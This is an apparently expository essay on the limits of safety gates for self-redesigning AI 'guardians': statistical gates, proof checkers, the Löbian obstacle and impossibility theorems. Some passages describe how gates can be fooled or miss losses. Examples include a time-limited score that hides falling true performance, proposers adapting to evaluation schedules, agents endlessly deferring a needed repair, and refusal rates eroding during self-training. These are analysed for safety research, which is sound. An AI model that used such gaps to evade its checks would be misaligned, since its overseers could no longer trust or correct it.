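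He considers gates that sort proposals by some measurement, such as a set of test results. Safe and unsafe proposals give overlapping measurements, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. For each possible measurement, let L be how many times likelier it is from a safe proposal than from an unsafe one. Let the indicator 1_A be 1 if the gate accepts that measurement and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over unsafe proposals, which E stands for here, gives

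f_n = E[1_A] and t_n = E[L × 1_A]

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any q above 1,

E[L × 1_A] ≤ (E[L^q])^(1/q) × (E[1_A])^(1−1/q)

The indicator needs no exponent inside its average, because 0 and 1 are the same raised to any positive power. Writing C for the factor that involves L, the result is

t_n ≤ C × f_n^(1−1/q)

C depends on how much the measurements overlap, but not on how strict the gate is. So a stricter gate must also accept fewer safe proposals.

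Suppose the false acceptance rate is f_n = c/n^p with p above 1, and C is finite for some q greater than p/(p − 1). Then t_n is at most a constant divided by n^(p(1−1/q)). This exponent is above 1, so the sum of the t_n is finite. The expected number of safe changes that the gate ever accepts is therefore finite, and progress almost surely stops. For example, if p is 2, q can be 3, and t_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3). C is always finite for such a q if the measurements follow bell curves of equal width.

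The limit can be very low. Suppose the bell curves for safe and unsafe proposals lie one standard deviation apart, and the gate allocates a 1% budget by the schedule 6δ/(π²k²). If q is 3, then C is about 2.7 and the t_n add up to less than 0.33. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would have at least a two-in-three chance of accepting none of them.

Scrivens also calculates the most that such a gate can achieve over a limited number of proposals, which happens when the budget is divided equally among them. With a million proposals and a budget of 1, each gets a false acceptance rate of one in a million. The cut-off is then 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe proposal and 3.75 above the average safe one. About 87 in a million safe proposals score that high, so the gate accepts at most about 87 improvements.

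He contrasts this with 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe and so never accepts an unsafe one. He gets that number by assuming that the verifier can prove half of the proposals safe. When he tried a verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, the verifier accepted about 35% of proposals.

The 87 is just as sensitive to its assumptions. A budget of 1 is generous, because if all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept one of them on average. With a budget of 1%, the 87 drops to about 2. If the bell curves were three standard deviations apart instead of one, a budget of 1 would allow about 40,000 acceptances. At five standard deviations it would allow almost 600,000, more than the verifier allows. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) measured a separation of less than a tenth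 of a standard deviation in each of three physical systems, which would allow fewer than two acceptances.

### Slower budgets and more evidence

The proof that progress stops doesn't work for every schedule with a finite budget. If the false acceptance rate falls as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is finite, but the sum of the upper bounds on t_n is infinite. With bell-curve measurements, the gate then goes on accepting safe changes forever, as Scrivens acknowledges, though extremely slowly. The limit of 87 in the first million proposals applies to every schedule with a budget of 1, and the limit for the first trillion is only about 800.

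Testing later proposals more thoroughly is a better way to avoid the theorem's limit. The theorem assumes that measurements of safe and unsafe proposals overlap as much for the billionth proposal as for the first, but taking more readings reduces the overlap. If one reading separates safe from unsafe proposals by one standard deviation, m independent readings together separate them by √m standard deviations. Under the same 1% budget, the gate can accept half of all safe proposals if it takes about 33 readings at the thousandth redesign and 60 at the millionth. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

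The readings must be new and independent. Scrivens points out that a committee of classifiers is still a classifier, so his bound also applies to a combination of ten that all use the same measurement.

He also shows that a gate which learns from labelled examples needs more and more of them, in proportion to n⁴ if its error rate must fall as 1/n². If each redesign supplies only a fixed number of new examples, the gate eventually has too few. His results don't apply if safe and unsafe changes never overlap, or if the guardian considers only changes from a set already known to be safe. They also matter less over short runs. In the first 100 proposals, a gate with a budget of 1 can accept about 9 safe changes.

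Wu and colleagues reach a similar boundary with a shorter argument. Suppose no test result is ever more than C times as likely for any candidate as for one exactly as good as the current version. The test accepts an equally good candidate with probability at most α_k, so it accepts any candidate with probability at most C × α_k. The expected number of acceptances over all time is then at most C × δ, which is finite. The argument also covers slow budgets, because it needs only a finite sum. But it requires a fixed limit on how strongly any single test can favour a candidate, and bell-curve measurements have no such limit.

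Nobody can tell from the boundary when progress will stop. If each test consists of 512 comparisons that end in a win or a loss, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, but the chance of accepting a better candidate starts to fall early. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with a 5% budget, the best possible test of that size would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with a chance of 62% at the first test, 15% at the tenth and 4% at the fortieth. They stress that not every system with a lifetime limit on errors has to stop improving, because their result doesn't cover a gate that can gather more evidence.

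A guardian that keeps growing may also need more evidence because of the complexity it gains. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that can change the kinds of models they use. In one example, a program fits curves to data and may switch to a more complicated curve whenever this helps. Each switch looks like an improvement, but a curve of unlimited complexity can fit any finite set of data and still predict new cases badly. They prove that such a learner keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if the complexity it can reach is limited. Their gate approves a change only if it brings a clear gain on separate data, and it caps complexity according to the amount of data available.

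### From a false acceptance to a fatal failure

A false acceptance rate is not the same thing as redesign risk. The guardian fails only if somebody proposes an unsafe redesign, the gate accepts it and the mistake turns out to be fatal. By the chain rule,

r_n = u_n × f_n × d_n

where u_n is the chance that the nth proposal is unsafe and d_n is the chance that an unsafe redesign proves fatal once the gate has accepted it. To last forever, the guardian needs the r_n to have a finite sum. The f_n don't need one.

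A gate with a constant false acceptance rate of 1% and bell curves one standard deviation apart accepts about 9% of safe proposals, a share that never declines. If the chance that the nth proposal is unsafe is 0.5/n², the redesign risks add up to at most 0.8%. In a million proposals, the gate would accept around 92,000 improvements instead of 87, at a smaller total risk.

The risk, which is the product of the three factors, can also have a finite sum when none of the factors does. If each factor falls as 1/√n, the risk falls as 1/n^1.5, which is fast enough for its sum to be finite. Over the first million redesigns, each factor has to shrink only a thousandfold for the risk to shrink a billionfold.

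So Scrivens's theorem shows that the gate can't by itself let a guardian keep improving without eventually failing if the gate's evidence stays the same. A guardian that relies on testing might still manage this with the help of a better proposer or the ability to reverse mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that a system can often restore an earlier version, but not the resources it has used in the meantime. The mistakes that get past a guardian's tests may also be the ones that its later monitoring misses.

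It would be hard to know whether the proposer was improving fast enough, because a claim that only one proposal in a trillion is unsafe needs its own evidence, and each redesign may alter the proposer. A gate can also approve only the changes that the proposer produces. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent makes one successful improvement and then has no chance of producing another that qualifies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a good enough change, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

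### Better on average, or almost never fatal

The amount of evidence a gate needs depends heavily on the claim being tested. The table uses a formula from Wu and colleagues to give a number of comparisons that is enough for the gate to have a 90% chance of accepting a candidate whose average score is one percentage point higher than the current version's. The last column gives the number of trials without a failure that would show, with 95% confidence, that the candidate's chance of fatal failure is within its allowance. Both columns use the schedule 6δ/(π²k²) and a lifetime budget of 1%.

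| Redesign | Comparisons to show a one-point gain | Failure-free trials to show the allowance is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290,000 | 490 |
| 10 | 430,000 | 49,000 |
| 1,000 | 690,000 | 490 million |
| 1 million | 1.05 million | 490 trillion |

The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of k, because each extra comparison reduces the chance of a misleading average by a constant factor. The number of failure-free trials needed grows much faster. If each trial has probability p of fatal failure, n trials contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, so as p shrinks like 1/k², the number of trials grows like k².

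For redesign 1,000, the allowance is 0.06 ÷ (π² × 1,000²), or about 6 in a billion. Approval requires three divided by that number, or roughly 500 million trials, all without a failure. The schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] would require about 300 million, and the slowest schedule in the earlier table about 30 million. On the 6δ/(π²k²) schedule, the first thousand redesigns together would require about 165 billion trials.

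A guardian may need fewer trials than this. It may be enough for the chance that a redesign passes its trials and then proves fatal to be within the allowance, without the guardian being 95% sure that the redesign's failure rate is. That chance is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most about 0.37/n for any p. About 60 million trials would then be enough for redesign 1,000, but the number required still grows in proportion to k².

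Showing an average gain can also take many comparisons. If the highest possible score is 100%, there is room for at most 100 gains of one percentage point. Among the first K accepted improvements, at least half must be no larger than 2/K. In the formula behind the table, halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons, so the number needed to show such a gain also grows roughly as the square of the number of improvements. A more efficient test could reduce that number when the two versions agree on almost every task.

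Cai and colleagues find a similar ceiling. Their gate accepts a change only if it gains more on tasks the agent used to fail than it might lose on tasks the agent used to do well. Suppose the agent fails 5% of its tasks, the gate permits an average change of 2% on the others, and measurement errors add up to 1%. Once the agent's average score reaches about 97%, the gate can't confirm any further improvement. They propose another rule that goes beyond this ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual losses, but the remaining gains get smaller and take more effort to confirm.

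### Older results on ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before anyone built self-improving AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer at that limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side until the first failure would take 114 years, and the evidence would still be weak because it would rely on a single failure.

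They also asked whether engineers could test less by extrapolating from a program's history of repairs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. At that pace the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but at ten test inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

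A guardian has no chance of surviving forever if each repair only cuts its failure rate to a quarter. A bug that causes failures a quarter as often takes four times as long to show up, so the failure rate falls only about as 1/t, where t is time, and that is too slow.

Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system with the same target would take 16 days if it received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Deciding whether to install a redesign could be a similarly rare event, but the redesigned guardian would be acting all the time.

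Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise accepted that some levels of software reliability are too high for anyone to confirm. A clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. Suppose a program has a constant failure rate, and an observer who considers every possible rate equally likely watches it run for a year without failing. The observer should give it only an even chance of getting through another year.

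Later writers mostly agree. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, says that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but that this limit is not low enough for systems such as avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that doing so is always practical.

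### A failure chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about the same problem when discussing how an AI could change itself safely. Yudkowsky asked what statistical method could show that the chance of failure was at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Steinhardt replied that the answer depends on the guarantee. He could use far fewer samples to show that two averages differ by at most 0.01, with at most a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong, provided the samples were not too dependent on one another.

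Both were right, but about different claims. For scores between 0 and 1, about 4.6 million independent comparisons can estimate an average difference to within 0.01, with only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong. But showing that a redesign fails only once in 10¹⁰⁰ uses would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ failure-free trials. A guarantee like Steinhardt's can make a gate extremely reliable about averages, but a guardian also needs to know about failures that hardly affect the average.

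Yudkowsky accepted that some problems have a structure that makes rare errors easy to rule out. If each trial independently had a 50% chance of exposing any flawed design, such a design would have less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 333 trials. A common method of checking whether a large number is prime works similarly. Steinhardt thought it unimaginative to assume that no such structure existed for self-modification. He added that if a problem had no structure at all, nobody could prove anything about it either.

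Yudkowsky saw the difficulty in the assumptions, because even 10¹⁰⁰ trials wouldn't be reliable evidence about the real world unless they came from almost exactly the same mix of situations, down to the 100th decimal place. The same problem arises with far less extreme numbers. Suppose one real situation in a million is of a kind the tests never include, and a redesign is fatal in 1% of those. Its risk is then 10 in a billion, which is above the allowance for redesign 1,000, and no number of further tests of the same kind would reveal it. More computing power could provide enough trials, since one computer could run 500 million in about six days at a thousandth of a second each, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

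Yudkowsky said he would accept a failure chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per change from any method whose assumptions were true. The only way he knew to achieve this was to reason about the machine itself. Each transistor already has a very low chance of going wrong. If somebody could prove that the code as a whole still works when any single instruction goes wrong, it would fail only if at least two faults happened at once. If two faults are independent and each has a chance of one in 10¹⁵, the chance of both happening is one in 10³⁰.

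## Theorems on approving redesigns by proof

A gate doesn't need hundreds of millions of trials if it has a proof that a redesign is safe. A proof covers every case, including those too rare to show up in tests. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to choose two 64-bit numbers, so nobody could test an adding program on every pair, but a short proof can show that the program always gives the right answer.

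Such a gate needs axioms, a specification and a proof checker. The axioms are the assumptions from which proofs start, including any about the hardware and the outside world. The specification states exactly what a redesign must and must never do. The checker verifies that each step of a proposed proof follows from earlier ones. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the guardian can leave the search to a program it doesn't trust.

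A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. If the checker is sound and the axioms are true, every redesign that the gate accepts meets the specification, no matter how many dangerous ones someone proposes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin recommends requiring a proof for every modification made by programs that can inspect and modify themselves. Such programs have been hard to analyze because the meaning of their code can change while they run, but Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth trying again.

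### When the risk comes only once

A proof gate can still fail if an axiom is false, the checker has a bug or the specification leaves something out. If the guardian uses the same axioms, checker and specification for every redesign, the possibility of such an error is a single doubt of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and it doesn't grow with the number of redesigns.

Hardware faults bring the risk back at every step. If a fault makes the checker accept an invalid proof once in a million checks, it will eventually accept one when given an endless supply. To reduce this risk, the gate can repeat each check on several machines and accept a proof only if every machine accepts it. If the faults are independent, the number of machines can grow as slowly as the number of backup copies. Starting with one machine and adding another each time the number of proposals grows a thousandfold keeps the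 chance of ever accepting an invalid proof to about 0.1%.

A changing world is harder to handle. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, but to prove anything about its surroundings it must assume how likely different environments are. Even to find a correlation between its actions and its observations, it must assume that its memory is reliable. If there is a fixed chance each century that one of these assumptions becomes false unnoticed, and the mistake is fatal, the guardian eventually fails. Extra checkers don't help, because the proofs are valid even though an assumption is false. The guardian would have to rely on fewer assumptions, or more durable ones, as time went on.

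The specification may also become inadequate as the guardian gains new abilities. People who write a specification before a technology exists may not think to forbid the technology's misuse. The omission does no harm until a redesign makes the technology possible, and a later redesign may expose another omission. The specification counts as a one-time risk only if there is a real chance that it is adequate for every ability the guardian will ever have.

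### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with a two-part program. One part deals with the environment. The other searches for a replacement program, which Schmidhuber called *switchprog*, and a proof that running it would bring higher utility, which the machine is supposed to maximize. The proof's axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code and what its designers know about its surroundings.

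When the search succeeds, the machine runs *switchprog*, which can rewrite any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof must show that switching now would bring more utility than continuing to search. The machine therefore can't switch to a mediocre replacement if its axioms imply that waiting for a better one would bring more utility.

The guarantee is about expected utility, which isn't the same as safety. Suppose the present program has a utility of 100, and a redesign has a 99% chance of raising it to 102 and a 1% chance of destroying everything, which has a utility of zero. The redesign's expected utility is 100.98, so the machine can correctly prove that it is an improvement and then install it.

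The designers could instead make the utility equal to the chance of never failing. A redesign would then have to raise that chance, as calculated from the axioms, which would satisfy the condition in Steinhardt's martingale argument. But the axioms would have to be good enough to calculate that chance, which nobody knows how to do for a machine in the real world. A machine that can't find a proof keeps its initial program and its standing risk.

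### The ball verifier

The verifier that Scrivens compares with statistical gates is much simpler. It starts with one design already shown to be safe and accepts any other design that is close enough to it.

Take a program that steers a vehicle around obstacles, with its settings stored as a list of numbers θ₀. Somebody checks it on a fixed list of journeys and finds that it never comes closer to an obstacle than some distance m, the safety margin. Let L be a number such that changing the settings by a distance d never shifts the vehicle's path by more than L × d. The verifier accepts new settings θ only if

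distance from θ to θ₀ < m/L

The path then shifts by less than L × m/L = m, so the vehicle can't hit anything on any of the listed journeys. The acceptable settings form a ball around θ₀ with radius m/L. Checking a proposal requires only one distance calculation, with no simulation or training data.

In a test on a controller with 240 settings, L was 13.75 and the radius was 0.0208. All 200 changes that Scrivens sampled inside the ball were safe. About 29% of proposals of the size he tried fell inside it.

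The guarantee covers only the listed journeys, and a new kind of obstacle requires a new check. The guarantee also depends on L being large enough. Scrivens has proved bounds on L for systems with up to 17,408 settings. The GPT-2 experiment had 147,456, and there he instead estimated L by sampling and multiplied the result by five as a safety margin. He counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, which is a much weaker standard than showing that a guardian won't cause a catastrophe.

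The GPT-2 result is also weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All 50 sampled changes within the capped radius were safe, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such changes are unsafe. Outside it, 8 of 100 sampled changes were unsafe, all at more than 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of those 8 lay within 97, the formula without the cap would have accepted an unsafe change, and the estimate of L was too low.

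Scrivens also derives a formula for L in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The resulting balls are so small that only about three and a half ordinary training steps fit inside the ball for GPT-2, and just over two fit inside the ball for a model with seven billion parameters.

A guardian could accept infinitely many changes inside one ball and never get far from its first design. If every design in the ball has a standing risk above some fixed level, the guardian eventually fails. To go further, it has to show that a new design is safe and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens's companion work chains balls together this way. The chain adds no new risk if the guardian proves each new margin and each new L from the same axioms, but if it estimates them by sampling, every new ball is another chance to make a fatal mistake.

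### The Löbian obstacle

A guardian that relies on proofs will eventually want to replace itself with a successor that also relies on proofs. If the successor is more capable, the guardian can't predict everything the successor will do. The guardian would like to approve it on general grounds, reasoning that the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, and that whatever it proves is true.

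Suppose the guardian and its redesigned successor use the same proof system T, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The guardian then needs T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every statement φ about the safety of an action. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T therefore can't prove □φ → φ for any φ that it doesn't already prove.

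The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. Any system with enough arithmetic contains such a sentence. The argument then goes as follows.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves □ψ. Combining this with step 1, it proves φ.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
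4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
5. T has now proved ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and from step 4 it proves φ.

If the guardian could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "this redesign is safe" for any redesign. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

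One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. A guardian using T₁₀₀₀ can approve a successor using T₉₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₉₈. After a thousand redesigns, the guardian uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

A guardian with a limited lifetime could start with a larger number, such as 10¹⁰⁰, but one that has to last forever would still run out. Mathematicians also label stronger systems with infinite numbers, called ordinals, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

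Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next is consistent, meaning that the next system never proves a contradiction. Consistency is enough for some safety claims. Suppose a consistent system proves that a program never gives a forbidden command. If the program gave the command at, say, step 5,000, the system could also prove that it did by following the program for 5,000 steps, and the system would then be inconsistent. So the program never gives the command. Consistency isn't enough for claims that something will eventually happen, such as that the guardian will repair a flaw.

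Fallenstein and Nate Soares also studied the opposite problem, in which an agent trusts its successors too easily. Suppose a machine must press a button once, at any time, and each version of the machine can either press it or leave it to the next version. If each version can prove that the next one will ensure the button gets pressed, every version may leave it, and none ever presses it. A guardian could postpone an essential repair forever in the same way.

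### Other ways to trust a successor

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why the guardian can't, in general, avoid this obstacle by acting on a proof that a safety proof exists, without the safety proof itself. A consistent system S that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that every individual case of a claim is provable and still be unable to prove the general claim. For example, S can prove that, for every number g, S proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". But S can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

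Letting the machine act on nested proofs of any depth, such as a proof that there is a proof that there is a safety proof, also does not help. The machine might prove "either the action is safe or there is a proof that it is safe" without proving either half, and then none of its rules would apply.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use. These logics become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid Löb's theorem and are still defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief.

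Another possibility is to keep the gate fixed, with the same checker and axioms, and let everything else change. Suppose every version of the guardian can act or replace itself only through this gate. To approve a successor, the gate then needs only a proof that the successor can't bypass it, which doesn't require proving from the axioms that they are true. If the axioms are in fact true, every action that passes is safe, even though the obstacle prevents the guardian from proving this in general.

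But a fixed test for approving redesigns can't improve. Its axioms include assumptions about the world, and if the guardian can never revise them, a change in the world could make them false. If the guardian can revise them, it has to decide whether the new ones are true, and a proof from the old axioms can't always settle that.

### Trust based on probability

An agent can also approve a successor because it thinks the successor is very likely to be good. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation with several theorems about when an agent doesn't want to change itself.

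Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Any plan that includes self-modification then produces the same outward behaviour as some plan without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

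This proof is short, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent settles every later decision in advance. A useful theorem should cover an agent that trusts its later self without knowing exactly what it will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

They therefore prove a similar theorem, under much stronger assumptions, for an agent that chooses one response at a time. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that the hardware runs the program faithfully.

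They expect that future theorems could relax the limit on self-modification, but not remove it for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can never see all the consequences of a change that affects infinitely many later decisions. A guardian that redesigns itself forever has this problem.

Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that the agent is content with its design according to its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, it may be content with a dangerous design. Approving successors by probability rather than by proof also means that the total risk must again be finite.

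### No automatic gate accepts exactly the improvements

The Löbian obstacle concerns a guardian that judges its successors by proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider every automatic gate that always reaches a decision, whatever method it uses. They ask whether such a gate could be both sound, which here means accepting only improvements, and complete, which means accepting all of them.

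They treat each version of an agent as a program and use the simplest possible score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0. A troublesome candidate q then works as follows:

- q runs the gate on itself.
- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that can use their own code, guarantees that there is a program q that is better than the current one if the gate rejects it and no better if the gate accepts it. So no gate that always halts can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

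Moser and colleagues show that the gate's task is still impossible even if it only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. They construct a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, while every other entry is a copy of the current program. If the gate picks the first entry, it has picked a failure. If it picks another entry or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

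Letting the gate decide randomly doesn't help either. If a gate flips coins, always halts and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a computer can run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. That would give a gate that is never wrong, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop an attacker from finding the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists. A gate that consults a human is not fully automatic, so the theorems don't cover it.

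For a guardian, accepting a fatal redesign is much worse than rejecting a good one, because the first ends the process and the second only leaves the standing risk unchanged. The theorem rules out only a gate that is guaranteed to avoid both mistakes. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that requires a valid proof of improvement, which can still accept many redesigns.

Such a proof gate misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could go through all possible proofs in order and list every pair of programs for which the gate would accept replacing the first with the second. But no computer can list every pair in which the second program improves on the first. To confirm that the first program scores 0, the computer may have to establish that it runs forever, which running it for a finite time can't show. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, somebody could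 add those pairs to the computer's list by hand. The computer could then list every improvement, which is impossible.

A guardian can miss infinitely many improvements without running out of them, just as a person who counts only the even numbers skips infinitely many numbers but can go on counting forever. The guardian needs an endless supply of redesigns that it can prove safe and that reduce its standing risk fast enough. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a supply exists.

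### When the score has a time limit

An automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it judges programs by what they do within a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues prove this for a gate that considers a limited number of proposals, runs each one up to the time limit and picks any that scores higher than the current program. The troublesome candidate cannot defeat this gate, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

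The gate can use a larger limit for later proposals, as long as it can calculate that limit in advance. The result also extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and the probabilities and rewards are known fractions. But the method may be far too slow in practice. With ten possible observations at each of 100 steps, there can be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of observations to examine.

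These guarantees apply only to the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues give an example in which that score rises with every redesign while the true score falls. There are 2k tasks, numbered from 0 to 2k − 1, and the correct output on each is 1. After i redesigns, the program does the following on task x:

- If x is less than i, it answers correctly at once.
- If x is at least i but less than 2k − i, it waits until just after the time limit and then answers correctly.
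- If x is 2k − i or more, it answers incorrectly.

It therefore gives i fast correct answers, 2k − 2i slow correct answers and i wrong ones. The gate sees a score of i, while the true score is 2k − i. Over k redesigns, the score with the time limit rises from 0 to k, and the true score falls from 2k to k. With k equal to 5, the figures are:

| Redesigns so far | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
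|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each redesign makes one slow correct answer fast and another wrong. The gate counts only the gain, because it never received the slow answers. No candidate in the example tries to trick the gate. If the tasks were ten kinds of emergency and every wrong answer were fatal, the original guardian could handle all ten, but the gate would approve five redesigns that left it able to handle only five.

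Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. This would help a guardian only if it did so before one of the newly fatal emergencies happened. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

A proof could reveal the loss without a longer run. One can easily prove from its code that the original program eventually answers all ten tasks correctly. A gate that required a proof about the true score would reject the first redesign.

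### Can a guardian rule out destroying itself?

Eubanks argues that an intelligent system that can modify itself can't be sure it won't eventually destroy itself. In his survival game, playing a zero is suicide, so a sensible player has a Rule Zero, "never play zero". But if the player can change its own rules, it must also make sure it never drops Rule Zero. A shortage of energy might lead it to change one rule, and the new rule might lead to another change. To be certain of keeping Rule Zero, it would have to follow every possible chain of changes.

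Eubanks connects this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. Eubanks concludes that there is no general method for telling whether self-modifying robots will destroy themselves.

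That conclusion is correct if the robots can run any program, but his next step isn't. He wants to reduce the chance of survival by a factor of 1 − Ω, where Ω is a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

Ω = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt

|p| is the length of the program in bits. (Eubanks's paper misprints the exponent.) If no program is the beginning of another, Ω is the probability that a program halts when coin flips determine its bits one by one. No algorithm can calculate all the digits of Ω, so Eubanks calls the factor an unknown "complexity tax" on every intelligent system.

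But a guardian's chance of destroying itself depends on its design, and Ω, which describes programs written by flipping coins, gives no information about that design. Ω also depends on the programming language. It is at least one half in a language where any program that starts with a 1 stops immediately, and less than one in a million in a language where every valid program must start with twenty zeros. The same guardian could be written in either language, so Ω can't measure its risk. Even if the factor were right, it would apply only once, and since Ω is less than 1, the guardian would still have some chance of surviving forever.

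Eubanks acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting what a particular program will do. He quotes Byron Cook, who led a project on tools for proving that programs stop and wanted them to work 99.9% of the time on programs written by humans. For a guardian, the other 0.1% is harmless if the tool gives no answer in those cases and the guardian rejects the redesigns. If the tool wrongly approved 0.1% of fatal redesigns, the guardian would eventually fail, unless such proposals became rare enough.

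A guardian can therefore be verifiable even without a general method, if it uses designs that are easy to analyse. Any given proof system leaves unsettled whether certain programs run forever, including some that do, but a guardian can avoid those designs. For example, a small, unchangeable program could check every command from the rest of the guardian and block any command to shut down for good. A short proof can show that no such command gets through, whatever the rest of the guardian does and however often it rewrites itself.

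It is much harder to write a specification that covers every way a guardian could destroy itself. The small program can block a shutdown command, but a guardian could also exhaust its energy supply, provoke a war or persuade somebody to remove the program. To rule these out, the guardian needs assumptions about physics and other agents, and a proof can't make those assumptions true. If the guardian adopts only designs it can verify, it may also be left with an ongoing risk that it could reduce only by adopting a design it can't verify.

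## Experiments on AI systems that improve themselves

Researchers have recently begun to measure how quickly a real system's risk changes as it keeps modifying itself, which theorems about gates don't establish. They change an AI system over several rounds and test successive versions, for example by counting how many harmful requests each one refuses.

The drop in the score from one version to the next is the harm added by that round. To last forever, a guardian needs the danger itself to keep falling fast enough, not just for this added harm to stop. If a system's refusal rate falls from 99% to 54% and then stays there, later rounds add no harm, but the system remains as dangerous as it was when the rate first reached 54%.

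### Safety lost during self-training

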